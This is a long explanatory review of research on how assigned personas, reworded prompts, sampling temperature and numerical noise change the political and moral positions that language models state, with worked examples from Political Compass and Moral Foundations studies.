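# How personas and prompts change the positions that language model agents state

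## What a stated position is and what can change it

A large language model is a program that continues text. If someone asks it about abortion, a border dispute or a fair rate of tax, it usually produces an answer, which people often describe as the model's opinion. The same model may give a different answer when a developer assigns it a character to play, when the user rewords the question, or when the conversation already contains other people's arguments. Researchers study these changes with questionnaires, persuasion experiments and debates between several models.

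Changes in a model's stated position matter when people use its answers as information about something else. Some social scientists use models in place of survey respondents and give each one an age, an occupation and a political party. Organisers of a civic deliberation, where citizens exchange reasons on a contested question, could admit AI participants to argue for a viewpoint. Software developers put one question to a panel of models and take a vote. A difference between two simulated voters, or a change of vote after discussion, means little if the answer would have changed anyway.

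### How a model produces an answer

A conversational model works from one long text made up of the system prompt, the earlier messages and the new question, in that order. The system prompt contains standing instructions from a developer or researcher. A persona is a character, role or social identity described for the model to adopt ("You are a conservative farmer"), usually in the system prompt. Instructions can also arrive later. For example, Claude Opus 5 accepts system messages in the middle of a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude developers. An agent is a language model that runs with its own instructions and conversation history and can exchange messages or use tools.

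The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the draw as a weighted random choice controlled by a setting called temperature. If the model gives a token the score z, the chance of drawing that token at temperature T is proportional to exp(z/T). Raising the temperature makes the chances more even. Lowering it favours the most probable token, which the program always takes at zero.

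Suppose a model's next token must be "yes" or "no", with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 69% and 31%, and at temperature 2 about 55% and 45%. At temperature 1, two runs of the same prompt would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

Longer answers leave more room for divergence, because each token constrains the ones after it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, notes that at any temperature above zero this dependence allows a model to give inconsistent answers to one question, even when the context is the same. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) by having two models reason five separate times about the same case, then asking repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the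 probabilities for a given case was associated with which piece of reasoning the model had produced.

Setting the temperature to zero often does not end the variation, although in theory it should. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The results varied because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on demand. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. When the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions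 matched.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined token probabilities and found that this numerical noise was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Contested questions on which the model is evenly split are therefore the most exposed to this noise.

A model can change its wording without changing its position. For example, it could write a hundred different paragraphs that all oppose the death penalty. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the small model gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero, and that at 0.7 almost every run of the two models tested produced a new text. Studies of positions therefore reduce each response to a label, such as "support" or "oppose", or to a number on a scale before comparing responses.

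Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any setting other than the default, so anyone who studies these models has to repeat the question and report the spread of answers.

### Position, belief and behaviour

A stated position, or stance, is the answer a model gives when asked whether, or how far, it supports a proposition. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "stated belief" for much the same thing and defines it as a response y to a question x, sampled from a distribution p(y | x). A single answer is therefore only one sample and may not represent the distribution well. The paper defines behaviour separately, as the model's choice from a set of available actions. For example, a model may endorse veganism when asked and then book a steakhouse.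 A footnote adds that neither the words nor the actions need match an internal belief.

Researchers disagree about whether models have internal beliefs that their stated positions could match, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the personas of historical figures such as Darwin. They then read the models' internal activity with truth probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones. With a system prompt alone, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name, birthplace and era in character every time, but its probe readings changed only a little. Scores on the probe's scale fell less for false claims that the character would have accepted than for false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected.

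*Persona Perspectives* (2026) concludes instead that adopting a liberal or conservative persona's viewpoint reorganizes a model's internal representations. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns obsolete science and the other partisan controversy. It is also unclear what the probes measure. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand and accept that their probes may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

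Smolin and Wilder ask whether the word "belief" helps an observer predict what a model will do, without examining the model's internals. They made 16 different requests about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The researchers then inferred one hidden number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. On this evidence, it is useful to describe capable models as holding beliefs, at least about unknowns of this kind. But each case concerned a matter of fact, such as whether a patient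 had the disease, so the experiment does not show whether one number would predict a model's answers about abortion equally well.

Studies of personas and persuasion can proceed without settling this, because they compare answers with other answers.

### When a change of answer is a fault

Whether a change in a stated position is a fault depends on what changed in the input. When a researcher repeats the same prompt, any difference comes from sampling or numerical noise. A 60/40 split between two positions may be reasonable on a close question, but it is still a problem for a user who asks once and takes the reply as settled.

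Rewording a question should not change a model's position, though it sometimes has to change the literal answer. A model that says "yes" to "Was Russia justified?" should say "no" to "Was Russia unjustified?" Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 political issues using such reversals, paraphrases, translations and prompts that contained arguments. In 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance never changed. Translation changed stances more than any other method, and models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used, which is hard to defend when the question is the same.

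Not all of the remaining 98 combinations are faults. Some of the prompts argue for the opposing side, and an argument may be a good reason to answer differently. The researchers also collected only one answer per wording, at a temperature of 0.9, so they cannot separate the effects of wording and sampling.

When a model is given a persona, by contrast, its answers should change to fit. A model told to play a conservative should answer as one, and a model that gave the same answers under every persona would be ignoring its instructions. It can fail by keeping to the persona only some of the time, or by letting the persona change answers it should not affect. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) defines consistency as coherent responses from the same persona across different tasks and runs. It is scored by entropy, from 0 when every response gets the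 same label to 1 when the labels are evenly divided. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.07 for happiness when it played happy or sad characters, and 0.40 for politics when it played political ones. The researchers also found spill-over, where a model assigned one trait also shows others stereotypically linked to it, as the paper's title suggests. Later experiments measure how steady one persona's answers are (robustness) separately from how much answers differ between personas (susceptibility).

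Whether a longer conversation should change a model's stated position depends on what the extra text contains. An hour of help with a spreadsheet should not change its position on gun control, but a report with new evidence on gun deaths might. If a persona weakens over the same hour, that is a failure for any application that relies on the persona.

An agent may also change its answer after reading messages from other agents. Deliberation is meant to allow this when the messages contain a good argument. The change seems harder to justify when three other agents disagree without giving reasons, although agreement among well-informed, independent sources is some evidence. The final answer alone does not show which of these happened, or whether the messages had any effect. The agent might have changed its answer anyway, so some experiments include a matched run in which it reconsiders alone.

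A model's actions can also differ from the positions it states. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests concern for animal welfare by giving models the authority to make purchases and recording what they buy, because models that give good answers about welfare may not act on them when booking. Stated positions and behaviour can change by different amounts, too. Geng and colleagues found that after debates with another model, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated positions shifted in 24.9% of cases and its behaviour in 40.0%.

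A gap between what an agent says and what it does is a fault if the question and the task test the same commitment, but often they do not quite. A booking agent, for example, must also satisfy a customer's request. The form of the question matters too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with their forced choices in concrete scenarios, and found that the two matched substantially better when the abstract questions allowed a neutral answer. Questions that demand one of two options make indifference look like a preference, which may explain some of the reported inconsistency.

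### Why every measurement needs a baseline

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions, then repeats them word for word, and 20 answers change. She then adds a new system prompt and asks again, and 30 answers differ from the first round. The flip rate, the share of answers that differ from the same agent's earlier answers to the same questions, is 20% for repetition and 30% for the new prompt. About 20 answers would probably have changed without the new prompt, so she can't attribute all 30 changes to it.

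Subtracting one rate from the other gives 10 percentage points, an estimate of the prompt's net effect on the flip rate. This difference doesn't show which answers the prompt changed, or that it changed exactly ten, because the prompt may have prevented some flips and caused a larger number of others. The estimate is also imprecise: if the two rates came from independent samples of 100, a 95% interval would run from about −2 to +22 points, which includes zero.

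The subtraction can fail completely when a model is very inconsistent. If the model answers "yes" to a question exactly half the time, a second answer will differ from the first half the time whatever the new prompt does, even if it makes every answer "yes". The repetition rate and the new rate are both 50%, so the apparent effect is zero.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, studied this problem in models that judge other models' output, a task close to that of a voting panel. They gave each judge every item four times, twice under one wording of the instructions and twice under another. They then subtracted the judge's agreement with itself under the same wording from its agreement across wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all where the judge had to give a rating from one to five. One judge showed a smaller effect when it ran inside an agent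 harness, the software that surrounds a model with tools and instructions, than when the researchers called it directly. This was because its agreement with itself had collapsed, leaving less agreement for rewording to reduce, rather than because of greater stability. The researchers do not interpret results where self-agreement is below 90%.

A better remedy, where the budget allows, is to draw many answers under each prompt. If "yes" falls from nine answers in ten to three in ten on a particular question, the researcher has some evidence about that question as well as about the average. Answer probabilities give more detail, where the model's provider exposes them. They can show "yes" falling from 95% to 85%, which a flip rate based on the most likely answer would miss because that answer is still "yes".

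Repeating the same prompt is one possible baseline, but it cannot separate the effect of a new prompt's meaning from the effect of its wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing the questions without changing the gender altered 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result does not show that the model is sensitive to gender. When they applied the same check to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The check did detect a clear gender bias when models guessed occupations from biographies.

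The equivalent for personas is to compare the effect of switching from a liberal to a conservative description with the effect of rewording the liberal one. Rewording alone can have a large effect in simulated surveys. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested three wordings of one demographic prompt, all with the same information, on models standing in for study participants. In one study of 468 participants, the simulation score for DeepSeek V3.2 varied by 13.3 percentage points between those wordings and by 24.4 points between four designs for the simulated participant. A researcher who tried each design in only one wording could easily mistake a difference in phrasing for a better way to simulate people.

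## The Political Compass Test under reworded prompts and assigned personas

The Political Compass Test is a free online questionnaire that places the respondent on a map of political views. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, but there is no neutral option. The statements concern personal social values (18), the economy (14), wider society (12), the respondent's country and the world (7), sex (6) and religion (5). The website combines the responses in a weighted sum and returns two coordinates, each between −10 and 10. The economic axis runs from left (negative) to right (positive), and the social axis runs from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive).

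Researchers began giving the Political Compass Test to language models soon after ChatGPT's release, because a chatbot with a political leaning might influence its millions of users. Most studies placed the models on the libertarian left. But a model's score is evidence about the model only if the score stays roughly the same when researchers ask the questions differently.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 12 studies that had used the Political Compass Test on language models by February 2024. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only five tested any other model. Six of the 12 very likely drew one answer per statement at a temperature above zero, which gives no way to tell how much of the result was random variation between runs. Only three checked whether their results held when the prompt changed.

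### Forcing a model to choose

Ten of the 12 studies used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four responses. Röttger and colleagues showed ten models all 62 statements and the four options without such an instruction, at temperature zero, and counted a response as valid if it chose a single option. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave no valid responses. The fourth GPT version gave one. The three Llama 2 models gave valid responses to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements, and two versions of Mistral 7B did so for 71.0% and 75.8%.

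The researchers then read 100 of the invalid responses. In 95 of them the model said it could not express an opinion, usually because it was an AI. It argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. A neutral answer is reasonable for many of the statements, but the test cannot score it.

The researchers tried four instructions to force the models to choose an option. The mildest told the model to answer only with the option's label, and the most extreme added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One version of Mistral 7B gave a valid response every time under all four. The GPT-3.5 models complied at least 80.6% of the time. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt threatened bad consequences, and GPT-4 gave few or no valid responses under any of the instructions. A compass position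 for one of these models therefore describes how it answers under a particular forcing instruction. If a model takes a side only when forced to, that side is weak evidence of a leaning that users would see in ordinary conversation.

### Rewording the question

In the next experiment, Röttger and colleagues kept the pressure constant and changed a few words of the opening question. They wrote ten versions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition", and tested the two models that had given the most valid responses, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5.

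Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map under all ten wordings, but their positions within it changed substantially. Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective", and −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the statement. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it perceives the statement to (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state your opinion". Each of these shifts is about three points, more than the distance between the positions that the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

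Rewording the prompt switched GPT-3.5 between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its thoughts, and disagreed when asked for its view. On the other statements, each model kept to the same side under all ten wordings.

Röttger and colleagues then removed the four options and asked the models to write something that took a clear stance on each statement, such as a blog post or an opinion column. GPT-4 labelled the results, and its labels matched those of human annotators almost perfectly. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under most multiple-choice wordings but disagreed in most of its written pieces. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. It agreed with one statement under every multiple-choice wording and opposed it in every written piece, so an answer that is stable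 in one format can still reverse in another.

All 42 of these reversals went from agreement to disagreement. The researchers report a net movement towards the libertarian right, but much of it may arise because the models tend to agree when they pick from a list and disagree when they write an essay. The direction of the movement would then depend on whether agreeing with the affected statements counts as left or right. Reversing the wording of half the questionnaire's statements would help to distinguish a political shift from a change in the tendency to agree.

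These results support the objection that the test's results largely reflect its format. Röttger and colleagues conclude more narrowly that claims about a model's politics should specify the setting in which researchers observed the model.

### Answers that survive rewording

When only some answers change with the wording, researchers can identify the stable ones and study only those. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) did this with statements from voting advice applications, websites that ask voters about concrete policies before an election and show them which parties gave similar answers. They translated 239 statements from seven European countries into English. For each statement, they obtained three paraphrases, a negation, and a version with the opposite meaning that did not use the word "not". They put the statements into six instructions, each with its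 two answer labels in both orders, and sampled 30 answers to every prompt.

An answer counted as reliable only if it passed every test. The 30 samples had to lean clearly to one side, with a 95% interval for the average answer that included neither 45% nor 55%. The answer had to stay the same when the researchers paraphrased the statement or swapped the labels, and it had to reverse when they negated or inverted the statement.

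Larger models answered more consistently. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) leaned clearly to one side on more than 80% of statements, compared with about 40% for Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer under all six instructions on 82.8% of statements, while the smallest Llama 2 did so on 35.9%.

Six students answered a sample of 50 statements and their variants as a human baseline. The researchers compared answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative when answers tend to be opposite. The students scored 0.90 between a statement and its paraphrase, and the largest Llama 2 scored 0.89. A perfectly consistent respondent would score close to −1 between a statement and its negation, but the students scored −0.69 and the model scored −0.36. The model therefore answered paraphrases consistently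 but often took the same side on a statement and its negation, which a test using only paraphrases would miss.

A tendency to agree with statements can also make a model look left-wing. In these questionnaires, left-leaning and centrist parties agreed with more statements than right-leaning parties did, so a model that agreed with everything would appear to side with the left and centre. Ceron and colleagues checked for this by analysing the "agree" and "disagree" answers separately, and the models matched left-leaning parties more often in both sets.

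The reliable answers also differed by policy area. The medium and large models consistently supported an expanded welfare state and a liberal society, and clearly or moderately supported environmental protection. Several of them, including the largest Llama 2, also favoured law-and-order policies, which are usually associated with the right. The models took no clear side on restricting migration.

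This is a good reply to the claim that every political answer is an effect of wording. It is a weaker reply to the objection about format, because all of these tests required one of two labels and none asked for an essay. When Mistral wrote essays, it reversed an answer that had stayed the same under every multiple-choice wording. The filter also narrows what the results cover. If a model answers only a third of the statements reliably, its profile is based on that third and does not predict its answers to the rest.

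### Newer models

The models in both studies are now several generations old. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test and two similar questionnaires to 26 more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model took each test ten times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 scored as libertarian left, and the exception, Cohere's Command R, scored as slightly authoritarian.

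Some models' positions varied much less than others' when the test was repeated exactly. The spread of the ten positions was 0.07 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.32 for GPT-5 and 1.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also had the most extreme average position, at −6.5 on the economic axis and −7.8 on the social axis.

The researchers tested a separate group of seven models with ten wordings of the opening question, derived from those of Röttger and colleagues. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the model accounted for 96.9% of the variation in scores and the wording for 0.5%. On the social axis, the shares were 94.8% and 0.6%. The researchers conclude that positions are largely stable under rewording, which seems to contradict the earlier result.

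The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wording accounts for a smaller share of the total variation when the models are further apart, and one of these seven landed on the libertarian right, where none of the other 26 did. The wording share also counts only effects that the models have in common. If a word moves one model to the left and another to the right, the two effects cancel. The earlier experiment contains a possible example, in which "perceives" produced the more left-wing of Mistral's two most distant positions and the less left-wing of GPT-3.5's. The newer study includes such effects, along with ordinary sampling noise, in the remaining 2.6% of the variation on the economic axis and 4.6% on the social axis.

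Even so, those remainders are small, and the newer models are probably steadier. But the experiment was a mild test, because it varied only one question in a long prompt. The rest of the prompt, which described a standardised academic survey and required a coded answer, stayed the same, as did the wording of the 62 statements. The researchers argue that rewording a standard questionnaire would require fresh evidence that it still measures the same thing. That is a fair point about questionnaires for people, but the experiment does not show whether the models react to the content of a statement or to its exact phrasing.

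The test method also had a large effect on their results. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B averaged −3.7 and −3.9 when it wrote out its answers in the repeated test. In another part of the study, the researchers took the permitted answer to which the model gave the highest probability, and it scored −1.0 and −1.3. The two positions are 3.7 points apart, further than any rewording moved Mistral or GPT-3.5. The prompts may also have differed in ways that explain part of the gap, but it is still a reason to be wary of comparing compass scores across studies.

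### Two hundred thousand personas

A persona is meant to change a model's answers. It also weakens the objection to forced choice, because a model that has no opinion about taxes can still predict how a given character would fill in a questionnaire.

The largest experiment of this kind is by Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*. They had seven open models answer all 62 statements from the perspective of 200,000 synthetic characters, such as "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics", using short descriptions from the PersonaHub collection. Four of the models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and three were large (70 or 72 billion). The researchers ran the test once with the plain descriptions and twice with a political label added, which produced more than 260 million answers.

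They always took the model's most probable answer, and their software blocked every token that did not belong to one of the four responses, so the models could not refuse. Zephyr, one of the seven models, answered everything here, but had given Röttger and colleagues no valid responses until they forced it. The design also yields only one answer per persona and prompt, so it measures how positions differ between personas but not how consistently a model plays each one.

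#### Personas without a political label

With the plain descriptions, most personas landed on the libertarian left in every model. The researchers divided the map into a grid and measured the share of cells that contained at least one persona. This share ranged from 14% to 35% for the small models and from 37% to 49% for the large ones. It rose with model size, from 14% to 37% within the Qwen 2.5 family and from 35% to 49% within Llama 3.1.

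The researchers describe this as a broader range of expressed viewpoints in larger models. However, one persona out of 200,000 is enough to fill a cell, so a few unusual personas can raise coverage considerably. The average distance of a persona from the centre of its group rose with model size in the Qwen family, from 0.76 to 1.28 points, but fell slightly in Llama 3.1, from 1.52 to 1.45. The larger Llama model placed a few personas farther out, but its typical persona was about as close to the centre as the smaller model's.

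Bernardelle and colleagues checked these results on a subset of 20,000 personas by changing the order of the four responses and by rewording the instruction in three ways. Larger models were generally steadier than smaller ones when the order changed, but not when the instruction changed. Rewording moved the average position by between 0.3 and 1.6 points, depending on the model. A second collection of 20,000 synthetic personas, designed around the United States, gave broadly similar maps.

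#### Adding a political label

In the second study, the researchers added a label to the start of every persona description, so that "a young mother who..." became "a right leaning authoritarian young mother who..." or "a left leaning libertarian young mother who...". The table gives the average change in each coordinate from the same personas without a label. As a baseline, the last column gives the average distance that rewording alone moved the unlabelled personas.

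| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social | Rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 | 0.29 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 | 0.73 |
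| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 | 0.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model to the right and towards authority. In the three large models, the two changes combine to a distance of 8.6 to 8.8 points. That is at least about ten times the effect of rewording, so phrasing is unlikely to explain it. The left-libertarian label moved the same three models by only 2.1 to 2.9 points. Mistral moved 1.4 points under that label, slightly less than rewording the instruction produced, so the size of the move alone does not show that the model responded to the label's politics.

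With 200,000 matched personas, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so Bernardelle and colleagues base their interpretation on the size and direction of the shifts.

Part of the asymmetry probably comes from where the personas start. If a persona already disagrees with an authoritarian statement, a left-libertarian label can move its answer only as far as "strongly disagree", whereas a right-authoritarian label can move it all the way to "strongly agree". Even a model that played both kinds of character accurately might therefore show unequal shifts. The experiment cannot show whether the models exaggerate one side, because it does not compare the labelled personas' scores with those of real people who describe themselves in those terms.

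Three of the small models, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr, moved to the economic right when told to play a left-leaning libertarian. Qwen 2.5 7B moved further right under that label than under the right-authoritarian one. Llama 3.1 8B and all three large models moved left when given the left-leaning libertarian label. The word "libertarian" may explain the rightward shift, since in American usage it usually means someone who favours free markets. Testing "left-leaning" and "libertarian" in separate runs would show which word causes the shift.

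The labels also affected how much the personas differed from one another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the personas' average distance from the centre of their group was 1.45 points without a label, 0.74 with the left-libertarian label and 2.28 with the right-authoritarian one. A left-libertarian coach and a left-libertarian young mother gave much the same answers, so the rest of the description had less effect than it did without a label.

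Bernardelle and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-5.1 with 100 personas. The labels moved the model's positions in the expected directions, and the right-authoritarian shift was visibly larger. They treat this result as exploratory because they tested only one commercial model with a small sample.

#### Themes in the descriptions

Users and developers often mention a job or an interest in a prompt, but rarely a political label such as "right leaning authoritarian". For the third study, the researchers sorted the unlabelled persona descriptions into 15 groups by similarity of meaning and compared each group with all the personas together. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, the history group appeared more often than expected on the economic left and the business group on the economic right. Personas with political or legal themes appeared at both extremes.

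The groups differed most on a few statements, mostly about the economy. History personas agreed more than average that corporations need environmental regulation and that land should not be a commodity. Business personas agreed less than average with the statement about land, and more with the statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support.

The study doesn't establish that a model gives more left-wing answers when the prompt says the user is a historian. Some descriptions contain political content, such as "a socialist historian from Oxford", and the researchers did not remove it before grouping the descriptions. The maps also show how unlikely each concentration of personas would be by chance, which depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the shift. A direct test would change only the occupation in a description and compare the change in answers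 with the change caused by a neutral rewording.

### From a score to a worldview

A model that reliably lands on the libertarian left does not necessarily have a left-libertarian worldview that will affect its other work. Ceron and colleagues define a political bias as a reliable preference on a particular policy, and a worldview as a set of reliable preferences that also fit together across policies. By that standard, the models they tested had biases but no consistent worldview, because they supported both the welfare state and law and order and had no clear position on migration. Averaging their answers into a single point on a map would hide this.

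The social axis is also difficult to interpret. Sakhawat and colleagues compared scores on the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values questionnaires and found that the economic axes agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9. The social axis of the Political Compass, however, had almost no correlation (0.03) with the authority axis of SapplyValues, but correlated at 0.72 with its scale of cultural progressivism. They infer that the Political Compass axis reflects cultural values more than attitudes to authority. But it correlated about as strongly (0.74) with the authority scale of 8Values. The SapplyValues and 8Values authority scales barely agreed with each other, so it is uncertain which of them, if either, measures attitudes to authority in a language model.

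The same researchers tested whether the scores predict behaviour. They had the 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles from far left to far right, and compared the ratings with media-monitoring organisations' labels for the outlets. On average the models placed articles slightly further left than the labels did, and they were much more accurate on far-left articles than on far-right ones. A model's questionnaire scores did not significantly predict its errors. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because nearly all the models lie in one quarter of the map, and a relationship is hard to detect with so few models and so little variation. The labels also describe whole outlets, so a model that judged an individual article correctly could still count as wrong. Even so, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a compass score predicts biased work.

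### Prompts with opposite slants

A more direct method is to skip the questionnaire and compare how a model treats two sides, without asking what it thinks. A researcher writes two requests that differ only in political direction, such as one for a persuasive essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one in favour of looser gun laws. People or another model then score both essays on qualities such as strength of argument, number of disclaimers and whether the model did the task at all. A consistent model would do about equally well in both directions. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published political-bias evaluations of their models that used prompts with opposing slants.

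Suppose a model writes a left-wing and a right-wing essay on each of 100 issues, and each essay is marked from one to five. If the left-wing essays score one point higher on 50 issues and the right-wing essays score one point higher on the other 50, the average gap is zero even though the model treats the sides unequally on every issue. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, would reveal this. Like a flip rate, it needs a baseline, which here is the gap between two essays written from the same prompt.

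If the grading model is biased towards left-wing arguments, it will give unequal marks to equally good essays. Equal treatment is also the wrong standard when the evidence strongly favours one side. For example, a model has good reason to add a correction to an essay claiming that vaccines cause autism but not to an essay denying it. Someone has to decide which issues are matters of value and which are matters of fact, and people with different politics may disagree about some of them.

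Asking a model for help with writing is also closer to how people use chatbots than asking it to respond to a list of statements. Bernardelle and colleagues cite IssueBench, a later project by Röttger and others, which uses realistic writing requests to measure bias on political issues. IssueBench found persistent biases across models, but these biases differed from issue to issue, so two coordinates on a compass could not represent them.

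## A moral questionnaire answered by one hundred personas

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked each of 100 personas every question ten times. The Political Compass experiment used 200,000 personas but did not repeat any question under the same prompt. Repeating the questions lets Costa, Alves and Vicente measure how much answers differ between personas (moral susceptibility) separately from how consistent each persona's answers are (moral robustness).

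### The questionnaire and the personas

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire comes from a psychological theory that people's moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns, or foundations. It covers five:

- Harm/Care: suffering, compassion and protecting the vulnerable.
- Fairness/Reciprocity: justice, rights and equal treatment.
- In-group/Loyalty: duty to a family, team or nation.
- Authority/Respect: obedience, rank and tradition.
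- Purity/Sanctity: disgust, chastity and things that people hold sacred.

Each foundation has six questions, for a total of 30. Half ask how relevant a consideration is when deciding whether something is right or wrong. The other half ask for agreement with a statement, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". Respondents answer on a scale from 0 to 5, and their score on a foundation is the average of its six ratings. Some newer work, such as *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), uses a revised questionnaire with six foundations.

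Costa and colleagues took their personas from PersonaHub, which also supplied the set of 200,000 personas. Their personas include a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, a hardcore fan of the football club Galatasaray, and a traditionalist who believes Christmas should be celebrated only in December. Most of the descriptions give a job or an interest but not the person's moral or political views.

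Each request told the model to role-play one persona and answer one question with a whole number, followed by its reasoning. The researchers sent every question separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. With 100 personas, 30 questions and ten repeats, each of the 15 models received 30,000 requests, all at a temperature of 0.1.

Models sometimes began their replies with a phrase such as "As a..." instead of a number. The researchers repeated these requests and, if necessary, looked for a rating later in the reply. If a model still gave no valid rating for a question, they dropped that persona from that model's results, so the models were not all scored on the same personas. Gemini 2.5 Flash had by far the most failures at the first attempt (1,924) and was also the most susceptible model. Comparing only the personas that every model completed would show whether the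 difference in personas affected the results.

### How the two measures work

Let μ(p,q) be the average of the ten ratings that persona p gives to question q, and let σ(p,q) be their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary.

To calculate robustness, the researchers average σ(p,q) over all 3,000 combinations of persona and question, then take the inverse:

R = 1 / (average of σ(p,q))

For susceptibility, they take one question at a time and calculate the standard deviation of the 100 personas' averages. They then average the result over the 30 questions:

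S = average over q of [standard deviation of μ(p,q) across personas]

S is measured in points on the questionnaire's scale. Its maximum is 2.5, which it reaches when half the personas always answer 0 and the other half always answer 5. R has no upper limit.

Suppose three personas answer one question repeatedly. Persona A always answers 4, B always answers 2, and C answers 2 five times and 4 five times. Their averages are 4, 2 and 3. The mean of these averages is 3, and the squared distances from it are 1, 1 and 0, so S is √(2/3), or about 0.82.

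A's and B's answers never vary, so their standard deviations are zero. Each of C's ten answers is one point from C's average, so the squared distances add up to 10. Dividing by 9 instead of 10, the usual correction for a small sample, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.054. The three standard deviations average 0.351, and the inverse of that average is an R of 2.85.

The 30 answers consist of 15 twos and 15 fours. These totals alone don't show whether the personas disagreed with one another or each wavered between 2 and 4. If C answered 3 every time, S would still be 0.82, but R would be infinite.

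### Reading the probabilities directly

Ten repeats give only a rough picture of how a model's answers vary. A rating with a 2% chance of appearing, for example, will be missing from about four out of five sets of ten. But the reply is supposed to begin with the rating, so the model's probabilities for its first token already describe the whole distribution. If p(n) is the probability of the digit n, then:

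average rating = Σ n × p(n)

variance = Σ (n − average rating)² × p(n)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. One request can therefore replace ten, and a researcher can adjust the probabilities to calculate the result at other temperatures without running the questionnaire again.

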